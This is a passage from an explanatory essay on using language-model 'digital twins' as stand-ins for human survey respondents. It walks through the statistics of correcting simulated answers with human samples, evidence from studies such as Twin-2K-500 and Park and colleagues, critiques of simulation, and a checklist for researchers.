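Peng and colleagues get their figure of about ten people for the typical outcome by squaring the average error, 0.352, which gives 0.124. But 1/0.124 is about eight people. Even eight is probably too high, because squaring each outcome's error before averaging would give the large errors more weight.

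Bang and colleagues tested 16 models. Thirteen estimated the percentage of people choosing each answer, without playing a respondent. The three smallest open models did this badly, so they answered as an individual respondent instead, and the researchers used the probability they gave each option. On 250 poll questions from after the models' training, the models were worth between 7 and 49 people on average, but accuracy varied widely between questions. On older surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Combining models barely helped, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all 16 together were worth 25 people, compared with 23 for the best one alone.

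A large number of twins also makes a wrong answer look precise. The usual 95% confidence interval for 1,322 out of 1,323 runs from about 99.8% to 100%, and adding twins would narrow it around the wrong figure. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to be reliable. For guesstimation, the limit would be about seven. If seven twins all guesstimate, an exact 95% interval extends down to 59.0%, which is just low enough to include the human rate. With eight twins, it extends down only to 63.1%, which excludes the human rate.

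### Finding out who guesstimates

Predicting "guesstimate" for everybody is right about 59% of the time, and the twins do no better at predicting individuals, so they also can't be used to learn what kind of person guesstimates.

Suppose 70% of people who are good with numbers guesstimate, compared with 50% of people who are not. Nearly 100% of the twins in both groups would guesstimate, so the 20-point difference would vanish. The same would happen with age, income or any other trait. Score guesstimating as 1 and declining as 0. Since the twin's answer is almost always 1, its error is almost always 1 minus the person's answer. If a trait raises people's rate by β, it lowers the twins' error by β, and a regression on the twins' answers gives

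β − β = 0

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that even mostly correct model answers can distort an estimated relationship if their errors are related to the trait under study. They cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. Using its labels in a regression biased the estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

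An experiment on twins could also lead to the right conclusion for the wrong reason. People's Quantitative Intuition scores did not significantly predict whether they guesstimated, and an analysis of the twins would almost certainly find no significant relationship either. But it would find none even if the relationship in people were strong.

### Testing whether something changes behaviour

Imagine a short course that raises the share of people who guesstimate from 59.4% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about

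n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. With these figures,

n = 7.85 × (0.241 + 0.210) / 0.106² ≈ 315

If a researcher runs the same experiment on twins, the twins' rate starts at 99.92%, so it can rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. With 315 twins per group, the most likely result is that every twin in both groups guesstimates. The researcher would then conclude that the course does nothing.

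This would happen even if the course changed the twins' odds of guesstimating by the same factor as people's. The course multiplies people's odds by 1.59, from 1.46 to 2.33. The same factor would raise the twins' rate by only 0.03 percentage points, and detecting that increase would take roughly 120,000 twins per group.

Recording the model's probability for each option would avoid this ceiling, because a probability can change even when the chosen answer doesn't. The researcher would still need human data to check whether the change was the right size.

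The Allais problem is a real case of an effect disappearing this way. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of the problem using the Twin-2K-500 data. People's choices differed by 0.534 standard deviations between versions. Every twin made the same choice in both, so the effect in twins was zero.

Simulated experiments can also produce false positives. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that repeated 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But where the human studies found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one up to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

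### Correcting the twins with a human sample

The simple version of prediction-powered inference described earlier always applies the full correction from the human sample. A refined version gives the twins an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = average of the sampled people + λ × (average of the other twins − average of the sampled people's twins)

At λ = 0 the twins have no influence, and at λ = 1 this is the simple version. The sampled people must be representative of the population that the other twins model, and the model must not have trained on their answers. With n people and N other twins, the variance of the estimate is

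λ² × Var(twin) / N + Var(person − λ × twin) / n

More twins shrink only the first term. The second term depends on the number of people and on how well each twin's answer tracks its person's. With the best λ and an unlimited supply of twins, the variance becomes

Var(person) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation across people. In other words, n people plus twins are worth n / (1 − ρ²) people. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb: the required human sample falls by about ρ². A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the people, and a correlation of 0.1 saves 1%.

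The 40.5-point error does no damage here, because the method removes it. What matters is whether the twins distinguish people who guesstimate from people who don't, and only one of the 1,323 twins gave a different answer from the rest. At best, that twin represents someone who also declined. The correlation would then be

ρ = √(0.594 / 0.406) / √1322 = 0.033

If the person made a rough estimate, it would be −0.023. Even in the better case, 500 people plus unlimited twins of this kind are equivalent to 500 / (1 − 0.0011), or 500.6 people.

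The same calculation gives much better results for some of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation | What 500 people are worth with unlimited twins |
|---|---|---|
| Own quantitative mindset | 0.513 | 678 |
| Organisation's quantitative mindset | 0.252 | 534 |
| Average over all 164 outcomes | 0.197 | 520 |
| Synthesis, if three twins summarised | At most 0.076 | At most 503 |
| Guesstimation | At most 0.033 | At most 501 |

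So twins can be useful for the self-ratings, but their number is limited. With 500 people from the panel and the twins of the other 1,558, the equivalent sample size falls from 678 people to about 624. That saves giving 124 people a 13-minute survey, which would cost roughly $400 at the rate Toubia and colleagues paid. The 2,058 profiles behind the twins cost about $76,000 in payments to participants, so they would have to be used in many studies to pay for themselves.

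### When adding twins makes an estimate worse

The simplest mistake is to treat twins as extra participants. Pooling 500 people who guesstimate at the human rate with 1,323 twins gives an estimate of 89%.

The full correction (λ = 1) avoids this bias but can make the estimate less precise. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows that it makes the estimate more precise only if a one-point difference between twins' answers corresponds, on average, to a difference of at least half a point between the answers of the people they model. That difference is 0.65 points for people's own quantitative mindset, so the full correction would help. It is only 0.39 and 0.34 points for the two ratings of their organisation, so ignoring the twins would be better there than giving them full weight.

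Choosing the best λ solves this in theory, but the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small human sample, and errors in that estimate can outweigh the benefit. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for answers that follow a bell curve, twins help only if the correlation is greater than 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people in the sample. With 500 people the threshold is 0.045, above the 0.033 possible for guesstimation. This rule is only a rough guide for yes-or-no answers, but under it the twins would be slightly harmful until the human sample passed about 900. About 62% of random samples of 500 from the 1,323 people would also miss the one whose twin declined. All the twins in such a sample would give the same answer, so λ could not be estimated.

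For experiments, Arbour and colleagues recommend the simpler method of entering each twin's prediction into an ordinary regression, as one would a person's age. The regression gives useless predictions a weight near zero, so they do little harm in a reasonably large sample. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a similar approach, which keeps the estimated effect unbiased however inaccurate the model is. Arbour and colleagues tested their method on survey experiments with digital twins, an email marketing test and an experiment on a technology platform, and describe the gains as "real if modest".

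They also advise using the model's probabilities instead of its final answers, which could matter a lot for guesstimation because the limit of 0.033 applies only to the twins' yes-or-no answers. If GPT-4.1 put the probability of guesstimating at 99.9% for one person and 97% for another, the difference could be informative even though both twins would almost always guesstimate. XGBoost's predictions from the same profiles had an average correlation of just under 0.29 with people's answers. If the model's probabilities did equally well on guesstimation, they would make a sample of 500 people as informative as one of about 546.

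Published gains are of a similar size. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues gained up to 14% by combining model answers with 100 human responses in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025).

Researchers can also put human answers in the prompt. Bang and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to estimate the results of weekly US polls. With no other results in the prompt, its estimates were equivalent to a sample of 31 people. That rose to 38.5 with real results from three other questions in the same poll, and to 50.5 with half of the poll. Closely related questions, such as the popularity of another politician, helped most. A researcher who knew how many people guesstimate on one problem might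 therefore get a much better estimate for the next.

### Replacing part of a human sample

Wang and colleagues asked when twins can replace some of the people in a study without making the result less precise. They call this *statistical substitutability*. Suppose a study needs N₀ people but has only n. Since n people plus unlimited twins are worth n / (1 − ρ²), the twins can make up the shortfall only if

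ρ² > 1 − n / N₀

Replacing 10% of the people requires a correlation above 0.316. For guesstimation, twins could replace at most one person in about 900.

In an experiment, the relevant correlation is the one within each condition. If a new wording increases risk-taking in both people's and twins' answers, the twins have reproduced the average effect. But they let researchers use fewer participants only if they also predict who is unusually willing to take the risk among people who saw the same wording.

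Wang and colleagues measured this for 12 classic experiments, using the GPT-4.1 mini twins that Toubia and colleagues released. The table shows six of them. Effects are in standard deviations of each group's own answers, so the twins' effects can look very large when their answers vary little.

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.003 |
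| Base rates | 0.851 | 3.846 | 0.033 |
| Anchoring on a redwood's height | 0.925 | 0.119 | −0.008 |
| Myside bias | 0.344 | 0.175 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance (a benefit put as 98% or as 500 lives) | 0.224 | −0.040 | 0.260 |
| Allais problem | 0.534 | None | Undefined |

The twins came close to the human effect in the framing experiment but did not help predict individuals' answers. In the proportion dominance experiment, they got the direction of the effect wrong, yet their correlation with individuals' answers was the highest of all 12 experiments. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

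None of these correlations reaches 0.316. Wang and colleagues hid some of the human answers and tested whether twins could restore the lost precision, repeating this 500 times for each experiment. At the studies' actual sample sizes, the twins never restored it, even when only 10% of the answers were missing.

In a smaller design, with 114 people instead of the planned 128, proportion dominance met the researchers' criteria in 17.8% of attempts and myside bias in 3.0%. But a correlation estimated from 114 people is imprecise, so a true correlation of 0.26 will sometimes produce a large enough estimate by chance. When proportion dominance passed, the variance fell by only 2.9% on average, while making up for the 14 missing people would take a reduction of about 11%.

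Wang and colleagues then tested twins on partisan attitudes, which should suit them better because a person's party is directly relevant. In a 2020 survey, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Correlations were higher than in most of the classic experiments, averaging 0.222 for GPT-5.4, the best of six models. Qwen3.8-27B reduced the variance most, by 6.9%, but only when the researchers set λ using the complete human sample. When they estimated λ from 115 people, all six models made the results less precise. This test was harder than usual because the researchers applied a correction learned from the 2020 respondents to twins of the Twin-2K-500 panel, and the difference between the two groups magnified any error in λ. With λ fixed at 1, GPT-5.4 reduced the variance by 1.5% to 5.1%, depending on the number of people.

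Human answers were much better at correcting the models' average errors. GPT-4.1 mini's estimates of how far each party exaggerates the other's hostility were off by 46.6 points on average, more than any of the real gaps, which ranged from 24 to 38. A correction based on 25 people cut the error to 15.0 points, and one based on 500 cut it to 3.5. However, the variance of the corrected estimates was within 2.5% of the variance of estimates made from the same people's answers alone.

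## Whether twins can stand in for human subjects

How much the normative gap matters depends on what twins are used for. Some researchers and companies want them to replace participants, while others would use them only alongside people. Some critics think a model's answers don't help predict what people would do on a new task.

### The case for replacing people

A model doesn't get tired, so a researcher can give it a much longer questionnaire than people would tolerate, or test it in a scenario that would be unethical with a human subject. Hullman and colleagues list other hopes, such as studying elites and small minorities who rarely answer surveys, or even people from the past. Toubia and colleagues name ten firms that were selling simulated respondents for customer research in 2025, including the polling company Ipsos. Peng and colleagues cite a report that one start-up, Aaru, raised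 money at a headline valuation of $1 billion.

Supporters most often quote an accuracy figure of 85%, which comes from the first version of a project by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and completed a personality test, five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

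Twins that had the interview in their prompt matched people's GSS answers 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* makes this result central to its case for simulation. Twins with only demographic facts reached about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), so the interview added roughly 15 points. The first Twin-2K-500 twins scored 88% on the equivalent measure.

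A November 2026 revision, using twins that run on Claude Opus 5.5, makes a stronger case. The last column shows each figure divided by people's own consistency.

| What the twin's prompt contained | GSS answers matching the person's | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
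| People, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

These twins also differed from the model's default answers more than those of Peng and colleagues did. Twins with both kinds of data matched a simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time and their own person 73% of the time. Twins with only demographics matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and their own person 61%. So a newer model with better data can move well away from its default, at least on questions about attitudes and background.

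Park and colleagues write that their findings "do not establish that simulated observations can, or should, replace human observations", although three of them, Park, Liang and Bernstein, cofounded Simile, the start-up that raised $100 million. They collected the data before the company existed.

### What 85% and 88% measure

Relative accuracy can be high even when a simulation uses no information about the individual. If 70% of people give the more popular answer to each yes-or-no question in a survey, a program that always gives the popular answer will match 70% of people's answers. If people repeat 80% of their own answers two weeks later, the program's relative accuracy is 70/80, or 87.5%, but it can't distinguish one person from another.

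Random guessing also scores well on this scale. In the first tests by Toubia and colleagues, twins had an accuracy of 71.72%, people 81.72% and random answers 59.17%. Guessing therefore has a relative accuracy of 72%. A fairer measure is how far the twins get from guessing towards people's own consistency:

(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 0.56

By that measure the twins are a little over halfway there, which is a respectable result but sounds much less impressive than 88%.

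Correlations computed across one person's answers have the same weakness. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic; in the Twin-2K-500 panel, the averages are 4.00 and 2.71 on a five-point scale. Twins that all had the average personality would therefore correlate well with most people. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 on the Big Five traits for twins given only demographic facts, but those twins' average error was 0.65 points, the same as predicting the sample average for everybody. Adding the interview and survey answers raised the correlation to 0.86 and cut the error to 0.47, so the personal data helped, but much of the original 0.73 came from what people have in common.

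The correlation across people gives no credit for that, and on this measure the twins of Peng and colleagues averaged only 0.197.

### Where richer data did not help

Park and colleagues also measured eight ways in which simulated answers distort a population, such as too little variety or exaggerated experimental effects. Compared with demographics alone, the interview and survey answers reduced every distortion except hyper-rationality by 46% to 64%.

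In the economic games, simulated choices leaned further towards the most profitable option than human choices did. In the dictator game, for example, one player divides some money with a stranger who has no say, so giving nothing earns the most. The score for this lean was 0.042 with demographics and 0.043 with the richer data, against a human baseline of 0.013. Training an open-weight model on other participants' answers didn't reduce the distortion either, but reversed its direction, making the model too generous.

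This differs from the rationality that the guesstimation question tests, because sharing money with a stranger isn't a mistake. The lean towards profit was also small. But the result shows that a twin can improve a great deal on survey questions without improving on choices. With both kinds of data, the average error on the games was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

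Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what people value but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. Guesstimation poses a similar problem, since people's descriptions of their quantitative habits barely predicted whether they would estimate.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The commercial case for twins depends on how well they answer new questions, since companies don't need to buy answers they already have. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments that copied popular industry methods. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Newer models and combinations of models did not solve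 the problem.

Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. In an earlier Verasight test, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, pollsters and market researchers supplied the questions, which made it harder for the company to pick ones that models get wrong. Models given demographic facts failed to reproduce the answers of 2,000 US adults on both political and non-political topics. In *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, explained that Pew, which also depends on human respondents, doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion.

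Trump's approval rating is in the news every week, so a model can get close to it without simulating anyone. This makes the 2.1-point error poor evidence of how well the system would predict people's responses to a new product or a newly written judgement task.

### Using twins alongside people

Hullman and colleagues contrast two strategies for drawing conclusions about people from simulated answers. In the first, heuristic validation, a researcher compares the model with people on some questions, finds a good match, and then uses the model alone on related questions. In the second, statistical calibration, the researcher collects some human answers to the question of interest and uses them to correct the model's answers. Prediction-powered inference is one such calibration method.

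Heuristic validation does not protect against a normative gap. Suppose a researcher tests the twins on self-ratings of quantitative mindset, where their average almost exactly matches people's. Reassured, the researcher then asks only the twins whether they would guesstimate, and reports that 99.9% of Americans would. That figure would be 40.5 percentage points too high, even though the validation used the same people, model and survey.

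Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, describe two conditions that must hold for a model to safely replace human subjects outright. The model must not have trained on the questions, or its success on them will overstate how well it does on others. Its errors must also leave the estimate unchanged. If the estimate is a percentage, the errors have to cancel out, and if it is how guesstimation varies with age, they have to be unrelated to age. A researcher can't check this without the human data that the model was supposed to replace. The guesstimation question was new, so the model had not trained on it. But nearly all the twins' errors were in the same direction, so they couldn't cancel out.

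Calibration removes the bias, but when all the twins give the same answer, they add almost nothing to the human sample. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, once a researcher has enough human answers to estimate the model's errors reliably, the researcher may not need the model.

They are more hopeful about exploration, where a researcher tries many ideas on a model and then tests the promising ones on people. Simulated participants could also help find a confusing instruction or a broken attention check before anyone pays for a human sample. A mistake at this stage may waste money or cause the researcher to miss a good idea, but it doesn't become a published claim about people.

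In a study of judgement, though, there is a serious risk that twins will hide good ideas. A researcher who first tried a guesstimation course on twins would see no effect and drop it. Small effects, which are common in the behavioural sciences, are also a problem. Hullman and colleagues describe a project in which simulations predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller effects.

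### Whether a matching answer is enough

Critics argue that models reach their answers through a different process from people, so a match on one task is no reason to expect a match on another. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with the 11–20 money request game in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*.

Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels, and each receives the amount they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, you should ask for 19 and collect 39. If you expect them to reason the same way and ask for 19, you should ask for 18 and collect 38. Each further step of reasoning lowers the request by one, so a request shows roughly how many steps a player took.

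Most of the 108 people in the original experiment chose 18 or 17, which takes two or three steps of reasoning. Apart from GPT-3.5, the advanced models Gao and colleagues tested tended to choose 20 or 19, which takes no steps or one. GPT-4 used fewer steps than GPT-3.5. In a variant of the game, people used fewer steps than in the original, while Claude 3 Sonnet used more.

Models can err in opposite directions on two games that are both meant to measure how far ahead someone thinks. In the game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average, capable models reason further ahead than people do. In the money request game, they stopped sooner than people. A researcher who used the first game to correct the models' results in the second would therefore have made those results worse.

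Gao and colleagues argue that models rely on patterns of probability and lack the bodies and the need to survive that shape human thought. They found that models failed for varied, hard-to-predict reasons, including the language of the prompt and the role the model was playing. Discover's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test* quotes their comparison of experiments on models to "a psychologist interviewing a parrot" to learn about its owner. Peng and colleagues also cite two sceptical papers from 2025, Lin's *Six fallacies in substituting large language models for human participants* and *Large language models do not simulate human psychology* by Schröder and colleagues.

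Success on one task may not carry over to another. Hullman and colleagues give the example that models sometimes define a metaphor correctly but fail to recognise one. We expect anyone who can do the first to manage the second, but that expectation comes from experience with people and can mislead us about models.

Supporters of simulation reply that a prediction can be good even if it comes from a process unlike the one it predicts. An insurer, for example, can forecast car accidents without modelling what drivers think. Supporters also point out that the models in the money request study are now old, and that none was given a real person's profile. Other games have given better results. Teo cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reproduced the human spread of choices in games of trust, fairness and cooperation, though some simulations were more generous than people.

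The insurance reply is correct, but it only covers familiar cases. An insurer has years of claims from similar drivers and would be much less confident about a new kind of vehicle. Similarly, a good record on attitude surveys is a reason to trust twins on similar surveys, but not much of a reason to trust them on guesstimation, where their record so far is one question with a 40.5-point error. The critics are right about untested tasks, but their argument doesn't rule out using a model where researchers have repeatedly checked it against people.

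### Twins as advisers

Peng and colleagues suggest that twins, which they describe as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans", may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies. Giving the normative answer more often than people do would then be an advantage. For example, someone who puts off decisions because the figures are incomplete might benefit from a twin that makes rough estimates and takes account of their tastes and budget.

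Using a twin as an adviser is a suggestion for future work, which Peng and colleagues did not test. An ordinary assistant has the same general knowledge as a twin, so the case for using a twin depends on how much the personal profile improves the advice. One could test this by giving people advice from a twin with a full persona and from one with an empty persona, without telling them which was which.

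To advise someone well, a twin also has to share that person's aims, though not their mistakes. In the mega-study, the twins rated online ad targeting as less intrusive than their human counterparts did, and gave answers more accepting of hiring by algorithm. A twin that helped someone choose privacy settings might therefore recommend less privacy than the person wants. It would also need to avoid guessing when a guess is inappropriate, and a guesstimation rate of 99.9% on one question can't show whether it does.

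Researchers would also have to judge success by whether people who followed the advice made better decisions, or were still glad they had followed it some months later. Matching the person's own answer would no longer matter much.

### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different uses in mind.

Twins' best results as replacements for human subjects come from the GSS, whose questions and results have been public for decades. Park and colleagues removed 27 GSS questions that resembled something in the interview, but the model could still have learned how Americans usually answer the rest. For a better test, a researcher could write 200 new estimation problems that vary the stakes and the missing information, pick 40 at random, and give those to both people and twins. Because the 40 are a random sample, the average gap between people's and twins'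 answers on them would be a fair estimate of the average gap on all 200, but it wouldn't support claims about other types of problem. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Manning and Horton that used this approach for economic games.

A company can estimate how many people would buy a product without knowing which ones, but an adviser or a psychologist who studies why people differ needs twins that distinguish one person from another. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can be accurate about individuals and still misrepresent a population. Their twins may be much better than those of Peng and colleagues at distinguishing people, but the two projects report different measures. Academic researchers could easily resolve this, because they can now apply for the participants' survey answers and the matching simulated answers and compute the correlation across people for each question.

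Twins might get a percentage wrong and still show correctly which of two treatments works better. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulated and human effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92, but with so few experiments the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The best twins also exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the effect size, so planning around an effect 4.9 times too large would mean recruiting about a twenty-fourth of the people required. To settle whether twins can identify the better treatment, researchers would need dozens of new experiments, including some on judgement and some where the treatment does nothing.

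Whether twins can replace human subjects depends partly on whether the study is about human error. It may not matter much that twins are too good at logic if a researcher wants to know what people think about taxes, but a twin that doesn't misjudge probabilities can't show how people misjudge them. To justify replacing people in studies of error, supporters would need a twin that makes human mistakes at about the human rate on new problems, without the prompt hinting at that rate. None of the twins described here has done this on guesstimation or probability matching.

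### Whether experts can tell in advance

Testing twins against people takes time and money, so researchers may want to rely on their own judgement about where twins will work. Peng and colleagues surveyed people to see how well they could predict twins' behaviour. They recruited 104 respondents through LinkedIn and the mailing list of a society for decision research, and excluded 36 under rules set in advance. The remaining 68 included 27 academics, 15 managers and 20 students.

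The respondents considered five experiments on green energy defaults, gratitude, the fairness of targeted advertising, online privacy, and the creativity of ideas by people and by AI. For each, they saw the average answers of people and twins in the control condition and predicted the averages in the treatment condition.

Predictions were less accurate for twins than for people. Peng and colleagues estimated from a statistical model that the typical error, averaged over the five tasks, was about 27% for twins and 20% for people. The actual effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of the average prediction in all five experiments for people, but in only two for twins.

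The difference in error is modest, nearly a third of the respondents were students, and none of the five tasks had a correct answer to work out. The survey also had no direct question about how far twins would differ from people, which is what a researcher most needs to know. But the respondents had been told how the twins behaved in the control condition and were still often wrong about what would happen next. A researcher with a new judgement task usually knows less, so checking how well twins do on it is better than relying on a hunch.

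### Checks before a judgement study

A researcher who still wants to use twins to study judgement can find the worst problems fairly cheaply.

1. Ask some people the actual question, even if similar questions have gone well. With 50 people, the margin of error on a figure near 59% is about 14 points. That is enough to detect a gap like the one on guesstimation, but not a gap of 10 points.
2. Look at how much the twins' answers vary. If almost all of them choose the same option, they are little use for comparing people or testing a treatment.
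3. Run the empty persona as well. If its answers are about the same, the personal data are contributing little, and the study is really a study of one model.
4. Compute the correlation across people for each question. Relative accuracy, or a correlation across each person's answers, can look good without it.
5. Include a problem where the best answer is to wait for more information, and an easy one that nearly everybody gets right. A twin that always gives an estimate will fail the first of these, whatever its score on the original task.
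6. Change the order of the options and the wording, and try a second model. If the conclusion changes, it was partly a result of the prompt or the model.
7. Decide before seeing the results how the human answers will correct the simulated ones, and report the estimate from the human answers alone next to the combined one. If the two are equally precise, the twins have added nothing.
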